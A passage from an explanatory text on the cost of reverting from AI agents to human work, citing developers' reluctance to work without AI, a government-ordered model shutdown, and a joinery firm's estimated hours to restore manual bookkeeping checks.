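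People may also refuse to go back. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of developers kept some tasks out of an experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. This shows reluctance rather than inability to work without AI, but a manager who wants to restore a check has to overcome both.

A firm can lose an agent for reasons unrelated to the agent's record. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down two models because of a government order over a risk the company considered minimal (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*). A business that relied on one of them for its month-end close would have needed a substitute immediately.

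Going back takes much more work for some steps than for others, and the joinery firm can estimate that work beforehand. Restoring the permission prompt on 400 payments a year would take the bookkeeper about 13 hours, at two minutes each. Taking back the year-end accounts would take her about 60 hours, at a minute and a half for each of 2,400 entries, all within a few weeks. If the firm has cut her hours since the agent took over, she won't have that time. The owner might then keep a failing agent because he has no alternative. Before he lets the agent do the year-end accounts, he should arrange for someone who could take them over, and have that person do one month's accounts by hand.
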